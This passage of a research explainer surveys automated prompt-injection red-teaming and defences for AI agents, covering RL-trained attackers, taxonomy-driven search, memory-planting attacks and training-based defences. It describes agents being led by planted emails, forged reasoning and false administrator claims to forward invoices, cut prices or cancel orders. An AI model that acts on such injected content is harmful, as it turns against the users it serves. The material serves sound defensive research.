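Two of the eight paragraphs in the group got the invoice forwarded, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight had worked, its advantage would have been 2.65 and that of the others −0.38, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer in the group.

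If all eight attempts fail, every reward and the mean are 0, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and the attacker gets no signal about which wording is better, even if one attempt got the assistant to open the invoice and start a draft. The advantages are also all 0 when every attempt in a group succeeds.

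Against a strong defence, most groups contain only failures. *AutoDojo* describes RL-Hammer's released settings as using groups of 32 candidates. If one candidate in a thousand works, about 97% of such groups will contain no success.

### Learning from rare successes

RL-Hammer trains the attacking program against a defended and an undefended model together. Candidates that all fail against the defended model may still get different results on the undefended one, so the program can learn from them early on. Yin and colleagues object that this takes more resources and may reward wordings that help only against the undefended model.

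PISmith trains its attacker model against the defended model alone and changes the training method in two ways. The first counters a loss of variety. When successes are rare, the attacker model tends to copy the few wordings that worked and stops finding new ones. Yin and colleagues measure variety by entropy, which is low when the model nearly always chooses the same next token. Whenever entropy falls below a threshold, PISmith adds a bonus for raising it. The bonus grows as the average reward falls. Applying the bonus all the time would have pushed the model into writing gibberish.

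The second change gives successes more weight. In plain GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so seven failures together count as much as the one success, although a failure says little about what would have worked. PISmith therefore multiplies the advantage of each success by

$$1 + (\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}$$

whenever the mean reward $\bar r$ is below a threshold $\tau$. Yin and colleagues give 5 as an example of $\gamma_{\max}$. With an illustrative $\tau$ of 0.5 and one success in eight, the multiplier is 4, which turns the advantage of 2.65 into 10.6. The multiplier can't help a group of eight failures, because it applies only to successes and the group has none. There PISmith has to rely on the entropy bonus to keep the wordings varied until one of them works.

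Another solution is to give failed attempts partial credit. Zhu and Yang, in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), list the tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal and measure how far through the list the agent got. An injection that makes the assistant find and open the invoice then scores higher than one it ignores. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, their attacker succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best other automatic method they tested. Chen, Zhang and Tramer, in *Learning to Inject* (2026), use a learned reward based on comparisons between candidates. Their attacker succeeded 21.88% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while fixed templates never succeeded.

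The changes to GRPO seem to matter a great deal on hard targets. Wang and colleagues collected results on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool responses. Against GPT-5-nano, PAIR succeeded in 1% of cases, TAP in 8%, plain GRPO in 24%, RL-Hammer in 96%, and both PISmith and PIMiner in 100%. On AgentDojo, PIMiner did better than PISmith against GPT-5-nano (53% to 38%) but worse against GPT-4.1-nano (63% to 81%). PIMiner's AgentDojo test had only 30 cases, so these gaps are not very precise.

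Training an attacker is expensive. PISmith's AgentDojo configuration generates 16 candidates for each of 280 task pairs and goes through the set ten times, so it has to run 44,800 candidates against the agent. Wang and colleagues estimate that even 10,000 queries to a model such as GPT-5 can cost over $100, whereas the queries for building PIMiner's library cost about $20, not counting the subscription for its own models. An attacker trained against one model also often does poorly against another, so a red team may have to train again for each new target. Once trained, however, an attacker can write injections for new tasks without a separate search for each.

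### One trick in many wordings

The attacker model earns the same reward for a new idea as for the fiftieth version of an old one. Suppose it finds that an assistant will forward an invoice if a newsletter contains a false statement that the user's summary is already finished. The same trick may work on a calendar task or a bank transfer, and each success makes the model more likely to use it again. The attacker settles on a few strategies and stops looking for others, which He et al. call mode collapse.

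Researchers have tried to prevent this by rewarding variety. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added a diversity reward to an attacker that practised on web pages and then had to attack through the results of function calls. Wen and colleagues tried rewarding injections that shared few words or whose embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent a text's meaning, were far apart. According to He and colleagues, RL-Hammer earned these rewards by changing upper and lower case, rephrasing, or adding irrelevant text in front, without changing its strategy. PISmith's entropy bonus has a similar weakness because it measures variety of tokens. It also shrinks once the average reward is high enough, which reduces the pressure to explore after the attacker finds something that works.

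To check whether the strategies repeated, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. They condensed the descriptions into a dictionary of strategies and measured how well it explained attacks from a separate collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. If RL-Hammer had kept finding new strategies, the score should have kept rising. Instead, it levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's score stagnated or declined after an early peak. Both attackers kept producing successful injections throughout. The score is a rough measure because it depends on a language model's judgement and a single outside collection, but it agrees with what RL-Hammer's developers saw.

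Repetition among the attacks matters more when developers train an agent on them than when they only test whether the agent can be broken, because training on thousands of versions of one trick may fix only one weakness.

### Working through a taxonomy

AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, built to find many kinds of attack, takes its variety from an existing list. The list is PIATLAS, a taxonomy that sorts injections by how they are constructed, whatever channel delivers them and whatever the attacker wants. Its six classes correspond to what the attacker manipulates:

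- which instruction the model puts first
- where the text appears to come from
- how easily a filter or model can read it
- the reasons for complying
- the situation the model believes it is in
- the form of its response

These classes divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

AutoPI can start with a fixed injection from the benchmark. It then uses a language model to write one short injection for each sub-technique, suited to the user's task and the attacker's goal. If none of them works, it revisits the failed attempts. A judge model uses the transcript to categorize the failure (for instance, the agent treated the text as data) and adds a sentence explaining why it happened. The first model uses this to write up to three further versions with the same sub-technique. The full procedure allows 529 attempts per scenario and stops at the first success. AutoPI needs no training or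 access to the target's weights, but it does have access to the user's request, the agent's tool calls and whether each attack succeeded.

Damianakis and Psounis ran it on 949 AgentDojo pairs against Qwen3.6-35B. They compared it with PIMiner, AutoDojo's attack generator, and Climbing the Hill, an RL attacker that trains on a series of increasingly robust models. The success rates below come from runs that used roughly equal compute, including training, except that AutoDojo used about three times its share. The technique counts come from longer runs of the rival attackers.

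| Attacker | Pairs broken, all four environments | Pairs broken, without workspace | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark text | 10.4% | 24.6% | 5 |
| AutoDojo | not run | 62.2% | 21 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 81.7% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 |
| AutoPI, full taxonomy | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed text only | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 |

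The two AutoPI rows use the same software with different search plans. One plan rewrites a text that already works fairly well and breaks more pairs, but nearly all of its successes keep a technique from the original. The other works through the taxonomy and breaks fewer pairs, but with a wider range of techniques. The successful attacks in Climbing the Hill varied very little, and over 99% of them included an appeal to authority. Damianakis and Psounis add that GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, settled on a similarly narrow range of attacks when it practised against a single defender.

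AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it writes its attacks from the same taxonomy that is used to measure their variety. To check for this, Damianakis and Psounis had a separate procedure label every attacker's injections from the text alone, and compared equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5, so AutoPI's lead was much smaller than in the table. On a measure based on embeddings, which doesn't use the taxonomy, PIMiner was level with AutoPI or ahead of it over all the pairs, but AutoPI led on those that the fixed text had failed to break. The claim that AutoPI finds more varied attacks holds up, though its margin over PIMiner is modest.

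The results against Claude Haiku 5.5 are much less conclusive. AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but those percentages come from small counts. It broke 6 of 97 pairs, while PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke 5 each and the fixed text alone broke 4. On the 57 pairs that AutoDojo could run, AutoPI broke 6 and AutoDojo broke 4. On the 41 scenarios of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, AutoPI broke 14, PIMiner 16 and Climbing the Hill 15. AutoPI's 14 included two that neither of the others broke, which is a reason to run more than one kind of attacker.

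A Google test cited by Damianakis and Psounis suggests how much a general search can miss. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker was limited to one technique, forging a turn in the conversation, the model resisted in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't pursue it far enough.

### Benchmarks that write their own attacks

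A search program can also replace the fixed attack texts in a benchmark. AutoDojo does this for AgentDojo's tasks, using a language model to optimise new injections against the agent and defence under test. In the table above, its attacks succeeded on about two and a half times as many pairs as AgentDojo's standard attack text.

Such comparisons depend on how much searching each attacker does. *AutoDojo* first compared its generator with RL-Hammer and PISmith on a matched budget, then trained those two to their published schedules, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. Both improved against nearly every defence, PISmith substantially, but AutoDojo's generator remained the strongest attack against eight defences. Generating new attacks for each model also makes models harder to compare, because each model faces different texts and part of any difference may be due to luck in the search.

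### Attacks that stay in memory

AgentDojo's tasks start with a clean agent and finish within one session. Some newer assistants keep files between sessions, including standing instructions, notes about the user, long-term memory and skills (packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs). Even if the newsletter didn't get anything forwarded immediately, it could get such an assistant to save a false rule about where invoices go. The assistant would follow that rule when the next invoice arrived, perhaps weeks after the user had deleted the newsletter.

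*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests the two halves of this attack separately. The inject stage starts with clean agent files and tests whether outside content can get something malicious saved in them. The trigger stage starts with the malicious instruction already in the files and tests whether the agent acts on it during a later task.

AutoRedClaw generates the user's task, the attack, the files and web pages the agent will need, and the conditions for success. It combines nine kinds of harm with twelve attack strategies, and tracks which combinations it has covered so that it can favour the others. It then rejects faulty cases, such as those where the agent would never encounter the attack or where the supposed damage is present before the agent starts, and runs each remaining case on a trial agent. After 1,500 generated cases, 20.1% of the inject cases and 46.1% of the trigger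 cases had produced a working attack, and generation cost at most $0.10 per success.

From these, Li and colleagues selected 330 cases as a fixed benchmark and ran them on seven harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and files. For the first five harnesses in the table, the figures are averages across up to four models. Utility was measured under attack.

| Harness | Inject: ASR | Inject: utility | Trigger: ASR | Trigger: utility |
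|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 78.5% | 69.2% | 72.9% |
| Nanobot | 64.2% | 80.2% | 73.5% | 75.7% |
| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 74.0% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 72.2% | 35.8% | 61.0% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 52.8% | 10.5% | 50.2% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 65.0% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 26.7% | 56.7% | 21.7% | 50.0% |

NemoClaw, ZeroClaw and SeClaw are designed with security in mind. SeClaw resisted most attacks but completed only about half of the user's tasks. When both systems ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, injections succeeded 62.0% of the time on OpenClaw and 6.0% on SeClaw, so the software around a model can matter more than the model's own resistance.

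Li and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell for no more than 1% of the attacks in AgentDojo, and conclude that the older benchmark is out of date for such agents. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between the benchmarks because AutoRedClaw keeps a case only after its attack has worked on a trial agent, OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AgentDojo did not filter its cases this way. When Li and colleagues ran the final benchmark on that same agent, the attacks succeeded 81.3% of the time in the inject stage and 90.7% in the trigger stage, among the highest rates they recorded.

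The trigger rates also assume that the attacker has already altered the files, so neither column shows how likely an outsider is to complete the whole attack. Agents were most easily persuaded to change the file that describes their persona, but they were most likely to obey a malicious instruction in the file of standing instructions. Malicious skills were the hardest to plant in almost every harness, because the agent has to find, sometimes download, and install a whole package.

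## Purple-teaming: turning discovered attacks into defences

Once a red team has grouped its successes by technique, it has a list of weaknesses that need repair. In cybersecurity, the red team's counterpart is the blue team, which defends the organisation's systems. If the two work separately, the attackers may have moved on by the time the defenders read their report. Purple-teaming, named for the mix of the two colours, has attackers and defenders work in one loop, so the attackers are still there to test each repair.

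AI developers use "purple-teaming" for both a working practice and a training procedure. In the working practice, people attack an agent, fix the weaknesses they find and attack again. They can change the prompt, a filter, the tools or the model. In the training procedure, a program collects successful attacks and the developer trains the agent's model to resist them. He and colleagues use the term in this narrower sense.

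### Attack, fix and retest

Suppose the red team plants its newsletter and the assistant forwards the invoice in three runs out of ten. The team saves everything needed to repeat the case, including the fake mailbox, the newsletter's wording, the model version, the system prompt and the log of tool calls. The defenders then read the log to find out what went wrong. They might see that the assistant reasoned as if the planted paragraph were a note from the user, and that the forwarding tool accepted an address the user had never written to. The developer can address the first problem by marking email text more clearly as outside content, and the second by having the program ask the user before it sends an attachment to a new address.

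Blocking the attacker's address would be quicker, but the assistant would then withstand only a replay of the same attack and would still fail if the newsletter contained a different address. The red team therefore retests with the original text, rewordings of the same trick, and new attacks by someone who knows about the repair. For example, if the program now asks for approval only when an address is new, an attacker might first try to get the address saved as a contact.

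The newsletter then becomes a regression test, a test that programmers keep after fixing a fault in case the fault returns. The developer runs it again after every change to the model, the system prompt or the tools. Twenty clean runs don't rule out an attack that works 14% of the time, because such an attack has about a 5% chance of failing all twenty times.

The test set also needs cases in which the assistant should act, such as when a user asks it to send an invoice to an accountant. Without them, each repair could make the assistant slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests, and nobody would notice until users complained.

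OpenAI follows a similar routine for jailbreaks. According to its GPT-5.6 safety documentation, it reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds a mitigation and tests again. It also used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to give many kinds of forbidden help, and plans to continue automated red-teaming while the models are in use.

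### How attacks become training data

Repairs to the prompt and the tools tend to close one route at a time. Adversarial training tries to change how the model responds to planted instructions in general. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, where the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,\,y)}\left[\max_{x\in C(\hat x)} L(\theta,x,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\hat x$ an original input, $C(\hat x)$ the set of altered versions an attacker could make of it, $y$ the right answer and $L$ the size of the model's error. The inner part finds the alteration that causes the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep that error small.

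With language models, searching for new attacks at every training step is far too slow. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gradient method GCG takes over half an hour for a single example. Developers therefore prepare the attacks before training. In the collections of He and colleagues, each entry contains a user's task, an attacker's goal and a text that made the agent carry out that goal. In the inbox example, these would be "summarise my mail", "forward the invoice" and the planted paragraph.

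Such an entry doesn't yet tell the model what to do instead, and the training methods differ in how they supply this. In supervised training, the developer runs the agent on the untouched mailbox, records its actions, adds the planted paragraph and trains the model to take the same actions anyway. Preference training shows the model a bad response as well as a good one, and widens the gap between their probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the tampered task itself, several times, and each attempt earns a reward. He and colleagues use the reward

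$$r = U\,(1-A)$$

where $U$ is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and $A$ is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. The assistant earns the reward only if it writes the summary and keeps the invoice where it is.

### StruQ: learning to ignore a misplaced instruction

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes an early supervised defence with two parts. First, before the input reaches the model, a program puts the developer's instruction and the outside data into separate sections, divided by tokens reserved for that purpose. It deletes any imitations of these dividers from the data and repeats this until none remain, because removing one imitation can join the halves of another. Second, training teaches the model to follow only the instructions in the developer's section.

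The training set contains no malicious text. Chen and colleagues took an ordinary collection of instructions and answers and left half unchanged. In a quarter of the examples, they added an unrelated instruction from elsewhere in the collection to the end of the data. They did the same in the last quarter, but put a fake answer before the added instruction so that the original task looked finished. Examples with no data section stayed as they were. The correct output was always the answer to the original instruction.

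StruQ stopped almost all handwritten attacks, which succeeded at most 2% of the time on the two models tested, and it caused little or no loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Attacks found by automated search succeeded much more often. On Llama-7B, StruQ cut the success rate of the search method TAP from 97% to 9%, but that of GCG only from 97% to 58%. On Mistral-7B, TAP still succeeded 36% of the time and GCG 56%.

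Chen and colleagues attribute this to how closely the attacks matched the task. About two-thirds of TAP's injections against the trained models were closely related to the original instruction, whereas the training examples had used random instructions. A model that has learned to ignore a stray question about dinosaurs in a programming task may still follow an injected instruction to forward an invoice when the mailbox is full of invoices.

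### SecAlign: showing the model the wrong answer too

SecAlign comes partly from the same researchers, who also blamed the training objective. StruQ's training raises the probability of the good response $y_w$ to a tampered input $x$, with the loss $-\log p(y_w\mid x)$. In a classifier with few classes, making the right one more likely nearly always makes the wrong ones less likely. A language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can produce $V^L$ different outputs of length $L$, so the good response can become more likely without the hijacked one becoming much less likely.

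SecAlign therefore gives the model both. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), an established method for training models on human preferences, with the loss

$$L=\log\left(1+\left(\frac{R_l}{R_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $R_w$ is the probability of the good response in the model being trained, divided by its probability in a copy from before the training. $R_l$ is the same ratio for the hijacked response, and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training leaves the good response as likely as before and makes the hijacked one less likely by a factor of $e^{50}$, the second term in the brackets shrinks from 1 to $e^{-5}$ and the loss falls to 0.007. Such factors are realistic for whole responses, whose probabilities are products over many tokens. On Llama-7B, StruQ brought the average log-probability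 of hijacked responses down to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300.

Chen and colleagues add one example's instruction to another example's data and use the first example's answer as the hijacked response. A program can therefore build the whole training set by joining strings, without anyone writing the bad responses.

StruQ and SecAlign were tested on two models against three optimised attacks that neither defence had seen in training. The strongest attack on Mistral-7B-Instruct succeeded 89% of the time without a defence, 27% with StruQ and 1% with SecAlign. On Llama3-8B-Instruct the figures were 97%, 45% and 8%. SecAlign didn't lower the quality of the models' ordinary answers, as judged by GPT-4.

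These are large improvements on a narrow test. The models answered single prompts and had no tools, and an attack counted as a success if the response began with one particular word. The robustness to optimised attacks also didn't last. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that attacks designed around the models' architecture later broke both defences.

### A bigger collection of attacks can make a worse defence

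StruQ and SecAlign trained models on simple, prefabricated injections. A natural alternative is to train on attacks that have beaten the agent, and a better attacker might be expected to supply better training data. In their November 2026 paper on PIPETTE, He and colleagues tested this with two trained attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer.

Each attacker was trained on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks in shopping, software repositories and daily life. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the pairs and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith collected 7,132 working injections and RL-Hammer 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, and attacked both copies with three methods absent from their training: a fixed attack that imitates the markers between turns of a chat, TAP, and genetic search.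 The most effective of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5% of test tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

The test had only 40 tasks, so the result amounts to 19 hijacked tasks against 11, as Help Net Security points out. The researchers also repeated the comparison with supervised training and with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings, but the gap was only one or two tasks in every setting except the first. These results show that a higher success rate in red-teaming doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but they are weak evidence that the larger collection did harm.

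The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. Adaptive attacks are slow to run, so He and colleagues used them where they expected them to matter. From each AgentDojo environment, they chose ten pairs in which a fixed attack had already worked on the undefended Qwen3-4B, preferably without stopping the user's task. The percentages therefore describe known weak spots, and an average over all tasks would probably be lower.

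Training also made the agents less useful. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training, but 29.9% after reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks and 15.5% after supervised training on them. He and colleagues suggest that supervised training goes wrong because the model only copies recorded runs and gets no feedback when it departs from them. It may learn to stop whenever an email contains something phrased as an order. Reinforcement learning gives feedback, but very little. An assistant that ignores the planted paragraph and then abandons the summary gets a reward of 0, the same as if it had forwarded the invoice.

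### Paying the attacker for new strategies

PIPETTE's first half is an attacker trained to avoid the repetition that He and colleagues found in RL-Hammer and PISmith. It uses the dictionary with which they had diagnosed the problem, a list of 32 basic strategies without details such as names and account numbers. A score $E$ from 0 to 1 says how fully the dictionary explains a new attack. The attacker still earns 1 for every success, and a bonus based on

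$$r_{\text{new}} = A\,(1-E)$$

where $A$ is again 1 if the attack worked. If the dictionary already contains the trick of declaring the user's task finished, another newsletter that uses it might score $E = 0.9$ and earn 0.1. A working attack on an unfamiliar principle might score 0.2 and earn 0.8. Nonsense that no strategy explains earns nothing, because it doesn't work.

PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps. It keeps the old entries when it adds new ones so that the attacker can't go back to an earlier trick and collect the bonus again.

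The attacker succeeded on more training tasks than either of the two it was compared with, and its attacks also made better training data. The table again shows the hijacked share under the worst of the three unseen attacks on the 40 test tasks. The ordinary tasks are AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, run without any attack. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of them and Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2%.

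| Agent and source of attacks | Training tasks broken | Hijacked: RL | Hijacked: supervised | Ordinary tasks done: RL | Ordinary tasks done: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 27.5% | 15.0% | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.75% | 47.5% | 12.5% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 70.54% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
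| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 27.32% | 27.5% | 20.0% | 25.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 41.07% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 35.1% | 29.9% |

PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four settings, which fits the idea that variety matters. But the result doesn't show that variety was the cause, because PIPETTE's collections were also the largest and the three attackers sampled differently. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they haven't checked the language model's scores against human judgement.

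### Credit for single tokens

PIPETTE's second half trains the agent, and mainly addresses the loss of usefulness. It first teaches the agent to make two checks before each action. The agent looks for any attempt in the latest tool result to redirect the task, then checks whether every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. For example, the agent may take the details of a requested payment from an email, but it may not make a payment the user didn't request.

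Reinforcement learning follows, with a finer signal added to the reward for the whole run. During training the developer knows exactly which words are the injection, and PIPETTE takes advantage of this. After the agent has written its next step, the program has the same model rate every token of it twice. The first rating comes with an added note that quotes the injection and tells the model to ignore it. The second comes with a note that quotes the injection and tells the model to obey. For the token $y_j$, the signal is

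$$r_j=\log\frac{p(y_j\mid \text{context},\ \text{“ignore it”})}{p(y_j\mid \text{context},\ \text{“obey it”})}$$

Suppose the assistant begins a call to the forwarding tool, and the token naming the tool has a probability of 1% with the first note and 60% with the second. The natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second is about −4.1. PIPETTE limits this signal to between −2 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.1, so the token's advantage falls by 0.2 (ignoring a small correction for the batch average). Tokens that continue the summary are more likely with the first note, so their advantage rises. An assistant that ignores the injection but fails to finish the summary can now get some credit for the part it did well.

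On Qwen3-4B, training with only the reward for whole runs cut the success rate of the chat-marker attack from 46.2% to 3.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 61.9% to 59.8%. Adding the two checks brought these figures to 2.4% and 60.8%, and adding the token signal as well brought them to 1.4% and 64.9%. Most of the protection against this attack came from ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks, while the token signal contributed most to the recovery in ordinary tasks completed.

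### PIPETTE against attackers that keep trying

He and colleagues then attacked finished agents with TAP and genetic search, revising the attacks over up to 250 attempts per task. The table shows the share of the 40 tasks in which an attacker succeeded at least once. Meta-SecAlign is a successor to SecAlign. SecOPD trains an agent to act as it would if the injection weren't there.

| Agent | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
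|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | none | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The results for GPT-OSS-20B are the most impressive because OpenAI had already trained that model to rank the developer's and user's instructions above anything a tool returns. The agents also stayed useful. Qwen3.6-27B completed 93.8% of ordinary tasks before PIPETTE's training and 92.8% after it, compared with 84.5% for SecOPD. Under attack, the share of user tasks it completed fell more, from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%.

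The rates of 0% to 10% come from tests with modest attackers and may not hold against stronger ones. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, and He and colleagues expect that a larger budget could achieve more. The searches adapted to the agent's responses, but they used their public prompts, which contain nothing specific to PIPETTE. An attacker who had read the paper would design attacks against PIPETTE's two checks. No test task appeared in training, but AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, so the training and test tasks share some tools and have some similar goals.

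PIPETTE makes only one pass, in which the attacker practises on the original agent and the agent then trains on the results. A second round could reveal weaknesses that exist only in the hardened agent. He et al. left this for later, partly because attacks on the hardened agent almost never succeed, which leaves the attacker almost nothing to learn from.

### GPT-Red: training attacker and defenders together

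OpenAI trains the attacker and the models it attacks at the same time, so that the attacker improves while those models are still beatable. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker model that started from GPT-5.5 and received about as much reinforcement learning as OpenAI's recent commercial models. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

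Under the threat model for indirect injection, GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unimportant files, but not privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to a coding agent. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack, and it can query the defending model a limited number of times. Sometimes it also receives the defending model's full run and token probabilities, which a real attacker sending a newsletter would not have.

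A round of this self-play, with an email as the place of attack, goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task and one of several defender models.
2. It picks the email that GPT-Red may change, and a goal such as sending a secret key to an outside server.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the draft until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
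4. Automatic checks look at the final version and give it a reward of 0 if it breaks the rules, for instance by exceeding a length limit.
5. The program inserts a valid attack into the email and lets the defender continue from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
7. Both models learn from the result.

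Wallace and colleagues tested parts of this design in smaller experiments on instructions that conflict with the developer's. Given the same number of queries, an attacker that revised one attack step by step did better than one that made independent attempts. Defenders improved faster and became more robust when they trained against a learning attacker instead of a fixed one. The attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, until the attacker found another. The attacker first made crude attempts to override the instructions, and later forged reasoning that the model mistakes for its own.

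PIPETTE keeps its attacker from repeating itself by giving it a bonus for new strategies, whereas OpenAI adds more defenders with different weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed models, then tested the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

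### How GPT-Red compares with people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *GPT‑Red*.

The human figure of 13% is oddly low, because in the original competition people broke even Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The two numbers probably measure different things. Wallace and colleagues describe their results as average success rates, and they made the comparison by replacing the human-written attack in each test case with a new one by GPT-Red. If so, 13% is how often an individual human attack worked, which is a poor guide to what hundreds of people could achieve together. GPT-Red could also test its attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting one. GPT-5.5 did about as well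 as the humans without such testing and much better with it, so part of the gap between GPT-Red and the humans comes from access to the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would miss.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked an agent in real use, which runs a vending machine that the company Andon Labs installed in OpenAI's office. The agent takes messages from customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order. At least one of these attacks relied on a false claim that the message came from a trusted administrator. OpenAI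 reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards are in testing.

### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. To test whether this training generalised, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by how often they worked, then trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded one dataset from each kind of task, and all agentic coding, from the training. The share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% on every held-out set and reached 89% on the best. This is good evidence that the training generalises, though many failures remain. Some of those failures are spurious, because some tests contain mislabelled and ambiguous cases that prevent any model from scoring 100%.

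The rates are much lower in the contest scenarios. GPT-Red, with full freedom to rehearse, succeeded in under 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, and each OpenAI model since GPT-5.3 had done better than the one before. The tests left out the finished product's filters and other protections, so Wallace and colleagues think real attackers would succeed less often. But the rates are averages over attempts, and GPT-Red may be able to break well over 4% of the scenarios at least once. When the researchers reran the attacks that people had written for the competition, none worked, though the grader mistakenly reported one success. Those people had no chance to adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would resist them today.

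The clearest gain against direct injection was on forged reasoning, which GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the time. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI says that the model's ordinary abilities didn't suffer and that tests for excessive refusal indicate it isn't simply turning down more requests.

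OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and in most of them its own attacker, GPT-Red, wrote the attacks. GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so its resistance to GPT-Red partly reflects familiarity. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to stop others from misusing it, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as far from solved. GPT-Red has been trained less on images, attacks that build up over several turns, and jailbreaks, so GPT-5.6's training presumably included fewer strong attacks of those kinds.

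## Standing instructions and markers in the prompt

Many developers build on a model that another company trains, so they can't use adversarial training themselves, but they control the text that their program places around the user's request and the emails. Meta-prompting here means wrapping user input and outside content in standing instructions and markers that specify how the model should treat them. Elsewhere, the word often means using a model to write prompts. Some defences combine the two. In *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024), a model studies a jailbreak that got past the current defences, works out why it succeeded and writes a new rule for the system prompt.

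### A plain warning

The simplest measure is a few sentences in the system prompt telling the assistant to summarise emails and never to follow instructions inside them. The model then has a reason to treat the planted paragraph as something to report. The warning adds a few dozen tokens to the prompt.

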